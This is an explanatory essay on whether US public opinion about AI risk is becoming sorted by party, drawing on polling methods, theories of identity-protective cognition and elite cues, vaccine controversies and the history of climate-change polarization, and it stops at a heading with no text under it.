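# Whether attitudes to AI risk are becoming sorted by political and cultural identity

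## What it means for views of AI risk to be sorted by identity, and how surveys can show it

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. The dangers they have in mind range from near-term ones, such as lost jobs, fraud and surveillance, to the more distant possibility that very capable systems escape human control and kill everyone. Political scientists call it sorting when opinions come to line up with existing divisions between groups, such as party, religion, occupation or how much people like new technology, so that a person's group predicts their opinion. Whether this is happening to views of AI risk is an open question. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the groups that matter most are the Democratic and Republican parties.

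When an issue is sorted by identity, many people judge a warning by which side the speaker is on. Without sorting, a voter who hears that an AI system might help someone build a weapon has little to go on except the claim itself and perhaps the speaker's expertise. Sorting also makes it harder to pass laws and keep them in place. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, interviewed in Stanford News' *Party sorting to blame for political stalemate, says Stanford political scientist*, attributed gridlock in Washington to each party becoming more uniform, which leaves much less room for compromise. A bill on a sorted issue therefore tends to stall, and if one party passes it alone, the other has good reason to undo it on returning to power. Such reversals would be bad for AI rules, since teams of inspectors and testing regimes take years to build.

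### Sorting without polarization

Polarization is the movement of opinions towards opposite extremes. Abrams and Fiorina (2015), in *Party Sorting*, describe it as the extremes growing at the expense of the middle. Polarization and sorting can each occur without the other.

A hypothetical town has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, who rate their worry about AI from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). In the first year, half of each party answers 2 and half answers 4. Ten years later, 90 Democrats answer 4 and 10 answer 2, while 10 Republicans answer 4 and 90 answer 2. The town still has 100 people at 2 and 100 at 4, so it has not polarized. But the party gap has grown. The gap on an answer is the share of Democrats giving it minus the share of Republicans giving it, and on the answer 4 it has gone from 0 to 80 percentage points. If instead everyone who answered 2 in the first year had moved to 1 and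 everyone who answered 4 had moved to 5, the town would have polarized, but the party gap would still be zero.

Fiorina (2024) argues in *Once More Unto the Breach* that recent American history looks like the sorted town. In the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, the national mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives has hardly changed in half a century, but the share of Democrats who call themselves liberal has more than doubled. As an example of the reverse, he cites the Vietnam War, which split the country violently in the late 1960s even though the Democratic Party contained both the protesters and many of the people who beat them up.

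Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a comment on Fiorina's argument, disputes the distinction between sorting and polarization. It holds that they are aspects of one phenomenon, because Americans became more polarized as they became better sorted. Part of the disagreement is about indexes that combine answers on many issues. Fiorina replies that a rising index can mean people have become more consistent across issues without becoming more extreme on any of them. For a single question about AI, it is easy enough to tell sorting from polarization by looking at the whole public's answers and then at each party's.

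Sorting can be harmful even when opinions stay moderate. Mason (2015) found that it had divided Americans socially more than it had made their positions extreme, leaving an electorate that agrees on many things but still cannot get along. Democrats and Republicans could likewise want much the same rules for AI but refuse to support each other's bills.

How much any of this affects elections depends on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote or talk about politics. AI's salience has been low. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct and 6% put AI among their top two issues. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the November 2026 midterm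 elections named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Salience and division do not always go together. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, coded the problems that people in 131 countries called most important and found that these matched the country's deepest division in only about a quarter of cases.

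### Four attitudes that polls run together

"Views of AI risk" can mean worry about AI in daily life, belief in catastrophe, support for regulation, or trust in whoever would regulate it. A person can have any one of these without the others, so careful studies measure them separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, treats perceived risk and trust in government and companies as separate influences on support for slowing AI down. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyses 14,239 responses, perceived risk predicted what people wanted from regulation far better than their left-right position did.

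People's worries about AI in daily life come from things they encounter, such as a child's homework, a job application or a fake video. Voters in both parties encounter these things, so there is less reason to expect the worries to divide by party than by occupation or age. Concern is also so widespread that it leaves little room for a gap between the parties. In a survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

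Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and few people can check a forecast of one, so they take their view from a scientist, a pastor, a president or a film. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) mentioned *Terminator*. As long as these sources are mixed, belief in catastrophe has no strong tie to party. If prominent voices on each side begin to disagree, a strong tie could form quickly.

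Regulation is a different case because the parties disagreed about it long before AI. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll published by an advocacy group, asked likely voters which of two dangers worried them more in regulating AI, then asked a parallel question about regulating business in general. The parties differed by at most 9 points on AI, compared with 34 to 40 points on business in general, depending on the answer. Views on regulating AI could come to follow the older party divide, but in November 2025 they mostly had not.

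Trust in the regulator depends on who holds office. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement about who should oversee it. A Republican or Democrat who wants strict rules may not want the other party's administration to write them.

### What a 22-point gap amounts to

In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) polled 2,140 American adults about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the technology was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points, but that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control.

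Some of that could be chance in who answered. Pollsters also weight answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other traits. Weighting makes the variance of the results larger than in a simple random sample of the same size, by a factor called the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect, according to Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator. A simple random sample of 2,140 would have a margin of error of 2.1 points, but the poll reports an overall margin of 2.9, so its design effect is (2.9 / 2.1)², or about 1.9. That is in the usual range; the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports 1.68 for an AI survey of 1,330 adults.

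Assume 900 people in each party group. Dividing by 1.9 leaves about 474 effective interviews in each, and the 95% margin on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 474 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 474) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 points. The true gap probably lies somewhere between 16 and 28. The assumption of 900 does little work here. A poll that AP-NORC (2026) ran in April had 1,198 Democrats and 882 Republicans among 2,596 adults, and the same proportions in September would again give a margin of about 6. Smaller polls are much blunter. For a July survey of 1,165 adults, AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) lists margins of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans, which combine to about 8 on the difference between them.

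So the gap is real. Whether it is large is another matter, and the common yardstick, as *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (2024) notes, is the correlation between an opinion and party identification. It is 0 when party carries no information about the opinion and 1 when it settles the opinion completely. For a yes-or-no answer and two groups of equal size, the correlation is the gap divided by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the two groups together who give the answer. Here p is 0.65, so

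r = 0.22 / (2 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ≈ 0.23

and the square of r, about 5%, is the share of the variation in answers that party accounts for.

The table applies the same formula to other questions. Two come from a survey described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, and the last row is an illustration of a thoroughly sorted issue.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Correlation | Variation explained |
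|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten humanity's future (Cobb County Courier) | 60% | 53% | 7 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Government should regulate AI strictly (Cobb County Courier) | 66% | 54% | 12 | 0.12 | 1.5% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 | 0.23 | 5% |
| Regulating business in general: the worry most Democrats chose (Demand Progress) | 65% | 25% | 40 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Invented example | 85% | 25% | 60 | 0.60 | 36% |

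The difference shows in how much knowing a person's party helps in guessing their view. Someone who guesses "too fast" for every partisan in the AP-NORC poll will be right about 65% of the time. Knowing each person's party does not improve that rate, because "too fast" is the best guess for both parties. In the invented example, knowing the party raises the success rate from 55% to 80%.

Still, 5% is not trivial by international standards. Across the countries that Ibrahim and colleagues studied, the party a person supports typically explained 8% of the variation in hostility to elites and between 1.5% and 3.5% on four other broad dimensions of opinion. The comparison is loose because their scales combine many questions and most countries have more than two parties. They also found that the correlation between a person's social and economic views is 0.54 in the United States, the highest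 of 96 countries, against a median of 0.01. This is a reason to expect more sorting there than elsewhere, since views on a new issue can become linked to opinions that already go together.

### How polls mislead

Question wording affects poll results more than most readers suppose. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two 2025 polls. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly. Pew asked whether they felt more concerned or more excited, and the concerned outnumbered the excited five to one. Answers to differently worded questions therefore can't show a trend. YouGov has asked about AI causing the end of the human race and, in a survey of technology in general, about "a technology" doing so. The second question, on which 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, also covers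 nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The word "concerned" is ambiguous too, since it can mean that respondents think extinction is likely or merely that it would be very bad.

The answer options a survey offers matter as much. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would. AP-NORC's September poll included "neither" as an option, and 39% chose it.

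Pollsters differ on whether to count independents who lean toward a party as partisans. In a survey published by the news outlet Puck (2026), 39% of people outside the two parties said, when pressed, that they agreed more often with Democrats, and 30% said Republicans. Leaners are usually less well sorted, so counting them as partisans tends to shrink the gap between the parties, and a pollster who changes the rule between surveys can produce an apparent trend even if no one's views have changed. Fiorina doubts the view, common among his colleagues, that most leaners are really partisans.

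Sampling is a particular problem for surveys on this subject. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to take surveys. Weighting can correct such a panel for age or past vote, but not easily for comfort with technology, which is one of the identities that might be shaping views of AI. AP-NORC recruits from randomly chosen households, which is better, though the cumulative response rate in its July survey was 7.4%.

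Advocacy groups also commission polls, and they choose the questions and what to publish. Their figures are most reliable for comparisons within one poll, such as support for AI regulation versus support for business regulation, and least reliable as estimates of how many people want a given law.

Statistical controls can help explain sorting, but they can also hide it. In the Cobb County Courier survey, party had no significant effect on support for regulating AI after controlling for race, education, income, ideology and other traits. This is evidence about why the parties differ, but the 12-point difference between them remains. And because party and ideology now overlap heavily in America, controlling for ideology removes much of the difference that would otherwise be associated with party.

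Survey answers are hardest to interpret when respondents have never thought about AI risk, because most people will still answer if an interviewer asks whether AI might end humanity. Fiorina points to a long tradition in political science holding that most people lack firm positions on political issues, and that a significant number adopt whatever their preferred candidate advocates. In spring 2026, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, but someone who has heard about chatbots may have no view on licensing them.

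Answers from people who have no real opinion can make the gap between parties look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 40% of each party answers at random, half yes and half no, while everyone else holds a real opinion and the gap among them is 30 points. The poll will show a gap of 18 points (0.6 × 30). If the random answerers later form opinions in the same proportions as the rest of their party, the gap will grow to 30 points. This is still sorting, but it comes from people forming opinions along party lines, not from anyone changing an existing one. A question's wording can also create a gap. If it mentions the president or "government regulation", people with no view of AI can answer as partisans, and the resulting gap doesn't reflect opinions about AI. Pollsters can partly guard against such answers by offering "don't know" and by asking how much people have heard. A better check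 is to ask the same people the same question some months later and see who gives the same answer.

### What would count as sorting

Sorting is a process, so no single poll can establish it. To show it, researchers must ask comparable samples the same question, with the same wording and answer options, over several years, and the gap between parties must grow and then persist.

Two polls are rarely enough to show that a partisan gap is growing, because the change between them has a larger margin of error than either gap. If each gap has a margin of 6 points, the change has a margin of √2 × 6, or about 8.5. A rise from 12 points to 19 would therefore be weak evidence of growth, but much stronger if a third and fourth poll continued the rise. The best test of whether a gap lasts is a change in which party holds the White House, since people tend to worry less about something the government oversees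 when their own party is in power. A gap that reverses at each handover would show that party affects the answers, but not that caution about AI had become part of Democratic or Republican identity.

Data of this quality are scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most surveys on AI are snapshots. The few exceptions it names include two questions that YouGov asks twice a year, one about losing work to automation and the other about robots surpassing human intelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked probability samples the same core questions about AI in February–March and June–July 2026 and broke the answers down by party. This design suits the purpose, but the two waves are only about four months apart and fall under the same president.

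## Why some risks divide people by identity and most do not

Most risks never become party issues. Americans split along party lines over climate change, nuclear waste and guns, but not over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off harmful radiation, though few of them could check the evidence on either of those points. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, infer from this contrast that division over a risk is unusual and needs a special cause. A lack of scientific knowledge can't fully explain the division, because people lack such knowledge about the undisputed risks too.

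Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, attributes identity divides over risk to the pressure people feel to agree with those around them. The political scientists John Zaller and Gabriel Lenz put more weight on politicians, whose supporters adopt their positions. These explanations lead to different predictions about a new risk such as advanced AI, although much of the evidence fits both.

### The cost of disagreeing with one's own side

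Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to accept or reject evidence according to whether the conclusion fits the standing of one's group. Kahan argues that one person being wrong about climate change does not make the climate any worse, because a single voter or consumer is too small to matter, but that someone who departs from the view of friends and colleagues can lose their trust. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, imagine two people whose colleagues might well shun them: an anxious environmentalist working at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax.

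Suppose, using invented numbers, that one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding climate policy, and that the right policy is worth $10,000 to the voter. Being wrong then costs that voter a tenth of a cent on average. If voicing the unpopular view at work loses the voter even $100 worth of goodwill, the voter has far more reason to agree with colleagues than to get the science right.

The incentive can work without anyone lying or making this calculation. People unconsciously look for evidence that supports their group's position and find fault with evidence against it. This does harm when everyone does it at once, because the public then fails to agree on facts it needs for good policy. In Kahan's account, the process starts only when people recognize a factual claim as a mark of belonging to one side.

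The argument that people can follow their group's view because being wrong does them little personal harm fits some risks better than others. A parent who is wrong about a vaccine may harm their own child, and a worker who is wrong about automation may train for a job that disappears. Being wrong about whether AI could destroy humanity does an individual almost no additional harm, so beliefs about catastrophe should be more open to group pressure than beliefs about one's own job.

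Kahan usually groups people by their values instead of their party. His surveys measure how far a person thinks authority should follow rank, gender and class (hierarchy), and how far they think people should look after themselves without interference from society (individualism). His theory, called cultural cognition, is that these values shape which risks people take seriously. Hierarchical individualists tend to doubt environmental dangers, because accepting them would justify restrictions on commerce and industry. Their opposites, egalitarian communitarians, tend to blame commerce and industry for inequality and readily believe that both are dangerous. These values overlap only loosely with party. In the 2012 study, the average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican.

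### From the white male effect to nanotechnology

In the 1990s, researchers noticed that white American men worried less than women and minorities about a wide range of hazards. Gelman (2005) quotes Finucane and Slovic's finding that this difference seemed to come entirely from about 30% of the white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, surveyed about 1,800 people and argued that values explained which white men were sceptical. The sceptics held hierarchical and individualistic values, and they doubted dangers that critics attributed to activities tied to their own status, such as industry and gun ownership.

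Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2012), disputed the alternative explanation that some men simply feel less fear. It noted that the usual evidence leaves out the things that do frighten white men, or at least those with hierarchical and individualistic values. Still, a survey of existing opinions cannot show whether values produced them, so a stronger test needs a risk on which hardly anyone has yet taken a side.

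Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was such a risk in the 2000s. In Kahan's experiments with about 1,800 Americans (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2009), some 80% had heard little or nothing about the technology, yet 90% immediately had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. The researchers gave some participants balanced information about the risks and benefits and gave the others none. Without the information, the cultural groups held much the same views. Among people who read it, hierarchical individualists were more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less so.

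This experiment is the most relevant to AI because it suggests that even neutral information about an unfamiliar technology can divide people who had no previous view of it. But the participants read a short text alone and answered at once, without hearing from friends or politicians. Nanotechnology has not since become a party issue. A division produced in an experiment may never appear in politics, and Kahan's later work accordingly puts more emphasis on how a risk enters public life.

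### Whether knowledge and skill widen the gap

For the 2012 paper, Kahan and his co-authors tested whether people disagree about climate change because they misunderstand the science, in which case the best informed should disagree least. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from 0 to 10 and to take a quiz on science and arithmetic. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4. Higher quiz scores went with slightly more concern among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap was widest among the people who scored best. The pattern for nuclear power was similar. Across the whole sample, knowledge made almost no difference to concern about climate change. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that the less worried answered 12.6 of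 22 questions correctly on average, and the more worried 12.3.

Those correlations are small, which the headline about knowledge polarizing people can obscure. Squaring them shows that quiz scores account for about 0.6% of the variation in concern within one group and 1.4% within the other. Most of the gap of more than four points must therefore also exist among people who scored poorly. The survey also can't show that learning science pushed anyone further from the other side, since people who care about an argument may study it more.

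In a spring 2013 experiment, Kahan's team gave 1,111 American adults a table of numbers. In one version, the table described patients with a rash. Of those who used a new skin cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse; of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them got better compared with 84% of the others, but most people see the large number 223 and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column labels swapped. In two further versions, the table compared crime in cities that had banned concealed handguns with crime in cities that had not.

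Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. In the rash versions, skill with numbers (numeracy) helped and politics made no difference. In the gun versions, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Liberal Democrats did better when the correct answer was that the ban cut crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it was that the ban raised crime. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan attributed the difference to skilled partisans stopping at the easy answer when they like it and doing the harder calculation only when they don't.

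The result became famous, but the data behind it were imprecise. The difference between those advantages was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. Numeracy appeared to give little help to people facing an unwelcome answer, adding 3 points (±16) for conservative Republicans and 11 points (±20) for liberal Democrats, but these margins are so wide that the true benefit could be substantial.

Later researchers often failed to find the extra effect of numeracy. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the gun experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Some reviewers call the result a failed replication, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count it as one of three mixed results, alongside six failures and one success, from Australia. Kahan and Ellen Peters replied to early critics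 that small samples of easily recruited volunteers do not represent ordinary citizens well enough to reveal the effect. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017) also disputed whether one of the failures, by Ballarini and Sloman, tested the original claim properly.

Stagnaro and his co-authors designed their study to answer the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a randomly selected panel, after one of the original authors had confirmed that it was representative enough, and extended the experiment to five topics: guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy just as much when the correct answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On guns, the original topic, political bias was strong among the less numerate and close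 to zero among the more numerate. This was the opposite of what Kahan had found, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

This is the better test because it has twice the sample and covers a broader set of issues. It still supports identity-protective cognition as a moderate bias, but removes much of the support for the idea that clever people are especially prone to it. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports similar results from an experiment. Participants favoured conclusions that matched their attitudes, and the more numerate were better at telling two fictitious studies apart, but the evidence on whether numeracy altered the bias towards one's own side was inconclusive. The 2012 survey found a wider gap among knowledgeable people. The replications of the numbers task do not contradict that finding, but they weaken Kahan's explanation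 of it.

### Disagreement without bias

James Druckman and Mary McGrath raise a more basic objection in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They argue that most evidence for biased reasoning about climate change is equally consistent with people trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

Two people can start with the same belief, apply the same rules of probability and end up far apart. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that humans cause global warming, and three independent experts tell them that humans do. One listener believes such experts are right 90% of the time. The other thinks they are political and right only 30% of the time. For a listener who thinks each expert is right with probability q, the chance that the claim is true after three such reports is

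q³ / (q³ + (1 − q)³)

which is 99.9% for the trusting listener and about 7% for the distrustful one. Neither has protected an identity, and each has reasoned correctly from a different view of the experts. Someone who watched only their conclusions might suspect the distrustful listener of refusing to face facts.

The numbers task partly answers this objection, because participants have to say what a table shows, not whether they believe it. Trust in the source should therefore matter much less. Prior belief might still matter, since a sensible person checks a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. When Stagnaro and his co-authors controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the topic, accuracy was still 8.1 points higher when the correct answer suited participants' politics, and a further 6.1 points higher when it matched their prior belief. Beliefs that the researchers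 measured poorly could explain some of the remaining political effect, but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

Bias can also have motives other than group identity. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) gave some of 4,000 American adults a selfish reason to play down climate change by letting them keep money that would otherwise go to climate charities. They found no evidence that such self-serving reasoning helped explain denial. This result is stronger evidence against self-interest as the cause than against group loyalty.

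Kahan's theory and Druckman and McGrath's lead to similar practical advice, despite their dispute. If people reject evidence because they distrust its source, as Druckman and McGrath propose, it would help to have people they trust deliver it. Kahan also recommends speakers from varied cultural backgrounds, because he expects that people will then feel less pressure to reject the evidence as belonging to the other side.

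### Taking positions from leaders

Elite-cue theory starts from the premise that most people pay little attention to politics. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, religious leader or other prominent figure that tells followers where their side stands. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), Zaller described opinion as forming in stages. People must first come across a message, which is more likely if they follow the news. They then accept it unless they know enough about politics to recognize that it conflicts with their values or party. When an interviewer later asks them a question, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

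While leaders of both parties agree about a risk, Democrats and Republicans who follow politics hear much the same message, and their views move together. Once the leaders disagree, these partisans diverge first, because they hear both sides and know which one is their party's. People who ignore politics diverge later or not at all.

Voters' views may also correlate with their party's because voters choose a party that already agrees with them. Lenz addressed this problem in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) by using repeated surveys of the same people. During the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over investing Social Security contributions in the stock market. Voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the view of the one they already preferred, and the issue did little to change whom they preferred. Fiorina similarly argues that many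 people adopt their candidate's positions.

Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, which made a cleaner experiment possible. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some respondents about a real conservative statement of his and others about a real liberal one, then compared their opinions with those of people told about neither. Many Republicans moved with Trump in either direction, although conservatives guided by principle should have resisted the liberal statements. Self-described conservatives were among the most likely to follow him, as were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people with little political knowledge. BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* reports that people's policy positions were quite malleable once they heard that their party's leaders disagreed with them.

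The finding about political knowledge can be consistent with the claim that attentive people follow leaders first, because the experiment gave the cue to everybody, while outside a survey people have to hear it before they can respond. Suppose 90% of attentive partisans hear a leader's new position and 30% of those accept it, while 20% of inattentive ones hear it and 60% of those accept it. Then 27% of the attentive will have moved and 12% of the inattentive, even though the inattentive are twice as easy to persuade. Zaller's theory allows for attentive people to be both more likely to hear a cue and less likely to accept it.

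Barber and Pope's evidence is also limited to one party and a leader with an unusual hold on it. People who answer seconds after hearing Trump's name may be expressing loyalty more than a changed opinion. The evidence also shows little about what happens when people's friends, churches or employers have already committed to the older position.

### Two vaccines

Kahan's best illustration of how a risk comes to divide people compares the vaccines for human papillomavirus (HPV) and hepatitis B. Both viruses can spread through sex and cause cancer, but only the HPV vaccine caused a political fight when it was new. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, attribute the fight to the way the HPV vaccine reached the public.

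In 2006 Merck obtained fast-track approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. This limited the vaccine to girls and women at first, because cervical cancer was the only risk serious enough to qualify. Merck then paid for a national campaign for state laws requiring the shot for school attendance. It hired Women in Government, a group known for favouring sex education and opposing abortion restrictions, and gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas. Perry ordered vaccination in his state, but the legislature overruled him. As a result of the campaign, many parents first heard of the vaccine through a fight over girls' sexual behaviour. Bills to require it failed in all but one of the dozens of states that considered them.

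Hepatitis B vaccination had been introduced with less publicity in the 1990s. Federal health officials recommended it for both boys and girls, and state health boards added it to school requirements without votes in the legislature. Parents heard about it mainly from their children's doctors. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reports that hepatitis B coverage was 90% even while legislatures were arguing over HPV, whereas 33% of girls and 7% of boys completed the HPV series.

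Experiments support part of this explanation. Kahan reports that information about the HPV vaccine divided people along cultural lines, and that the division widened when there were signs of group conflict, such as news reports about the dispute or advocates who looked like members of one camp. Without such signs, people of all outlooks tended to trust expert advice. Religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose approval of the vaccine if it was not compulsory.

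However, comparing only two cases cannot isolate a cause. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so officials could more easily present it as an ordinary childhood danger. Elite-cue theory fits the history too, because Merck moved the decision from health boards to legislatures, where politicians had reason to take sides in public. The contrast does show that resemblance between two risks is a poor guide to whether both will divide people.

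The contrast has since weakened, because hepatitis B vaccination now divides the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* (2025) reports that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, including people who lean toward each party, would be likely to recommend it for a newborn in their household. In January 2026 the health research organization KFF (2026) found that 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident that the vaccine was safe for children. At least eight in ten in each party were confident that the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were safe for children.

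Signals from political leaders are an obvious possible cause of the partisan split over hepatitis B vaccination. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had criticized the newborn dose, and his appointees voted in December 2025 to stop recommending it for all babies, while the federal government continued to recommend the polio and measles vaccines. But Annenberg finished its survey days before that vote, and newborn vaccination began to decline well before Kennedy took office. *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply* (Chatlani, 2026) reports that the share of newborns receiving the shot fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026, with the decline beginning around 2023. Conflict over COVID-19 vaccines may have spread to other shots. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) describes a wider loss of support for childhood vaccination compared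 with earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. Whatever the cause, hepatitis B vaccination became a partisan issue after more than thirty years as a routine recommendation for newborns.

### Predictions for a new risk

The theories differ most clearly on three questions that surveys can answer. The table includes Druckman and McGrath's alternative, which also makes predictions.

| Question | Identity-protective cognition | Elite-cue theory | Honest updating from trusted sources |
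|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gap grow with education? | Yes in Kahan's version, especially with scientific and numerical skill, once a view marks a group | Yes, through attention to politics, but only after leaders disagree | Only if educated people on each side trust more sharply opposed sources |
| Does it follow leaders' statements in time? | Not necessarily; activists, companies or news coverage can also give a view its group meaning | Yes, and attentive partisans move first | It follows new evidence or claims from any trusted source, including scientists |
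| Does it reverse when leaders do? | Slowly or not at all if friends and colleagues still expect the old view | Yes, fairly soon, among those who hear of the change | Only if people think the leader has learned something |

Education alone is a poor way to distinguish between the theories, because educated people tend both to be better with numbers and to follow politics more closely. Surveys need to measure these two traits separately. If the party gap widens with attention to politics but not with numeracy, that supports elite-cue theory. A gap of the same size at every level of numeracy would count against Kahan's stronger claim about skilled reasoners, but it would be compatible with the steady bias that Stagnaro and his co-authors found.

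Politicians follow voters as well as lead them, so a gap in opinion that appears in the same year as a speech may have opened before it. Timing is more informative if polls are frequent enough to show which came first. The best data come from interviewing the same people before and after a leader takes a position, and checking whether those who heard about it changed their views more than those who did not.

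The sharpest test comes when a leader reverses position. If followers reverse too, their earlier position was probably not a firm part of their identity, at least compared with their attachment to the leader. If they refuse, they may be protecting an identity, or they may have had reasons for their view all along. Telling these explanations apart requires asking people whom they trust and what their friends think. Cultural cognition also predicts which side will worry. If people come to see AI as a product of big business, egalitarian communitarians should fear it more than hierarchical individualists do, whichever party holds the White House. Such stable values would struggle to explain a gap between the parties that changed direction with each new president.

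## How climate change became a party issue in the United States

Climate change is the best-documented case of Americans coming to judge a risk by party. In 1997 Gallup first asked Americans when the effects of global warming would begin, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say they already had. By March 2026 the party gap on that answer was 54 percentage points.

The table tracks the answer over time. The 1997 and 2008 figures come from Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views*, those for the other years up to 2010 from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011), and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The last column is the share of variation in answers that party accounts for, treating the two parties as equal in size.

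| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 | 0% |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 | 1% |
| 2003 | 60% | 42% | 18 | 3% |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 | 6% |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 | 13% |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | 17% |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | 29% |

Democrats' views shifted first. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Democrats giving this answer rose by 30 points while the Republican share fell by 6, so most of the early gap came from Democrats becoming convinced. The Republican share then fell by 12 points in two years and has barely changed since, while the Democratic share has risen by another 12. Among the public as a whole, 61% gave this answer in both 2008 and 2026, although the gap between the parties grew by 19 points.

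### Before Kyoto

Environmental laws used to pass with votes from both parties. No senator opposed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, as Guber (2017) notes in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*. In 1990 the House voted 401 to 25 for a bill extending the law. The bill's cosponsors included Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who in 2015 tossed a snowball in the Senate to ridicule talk of record warmth. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, according to Dunlap, public support for more environmental spending was typically only about 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

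Global warming became news in the hot summer of 1988, but many people had little idea what it was. In 1992, 22% of Americans told Gallup that they did not understand it at all, a figure that had fallen to 3% by 2010, according to Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*

Limits on carbon dioxide threatened more people's livelihoods than most earlier pollution rules had. Equipment can remove much of the sulphur from a power station's smoke, but in the 1990s the only practical way to emit much less carbon dioxide was to burn less coal, oil and gas. That meant lower sales for fuel producers, fewer jobs in mining districts, and higher costs for manufacturers and drivers. Conservatives with no financial stake in the energy industry also objected, because emissions limits meant more regulation and a binding treaty would reduce national sovereignty to some extent.

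From the early 1990s, fossil-fuel companies and conservative foundations supported think tanks that disputed the evidence for warming. McCright (2009) notes in *Social Bases of Climate Change* that the think tanks promoted a small number of dissenting scientists, most of whom benefited substantially from their ties to these groups and to fuel-industry associations. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders also promoted the dissenters' claims. But McCright and Dunlap report that after 1997 many fossil-fuel companies, with the notable exception of ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science, which angered conservative activists.

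### Kyoto and the first signs of a split

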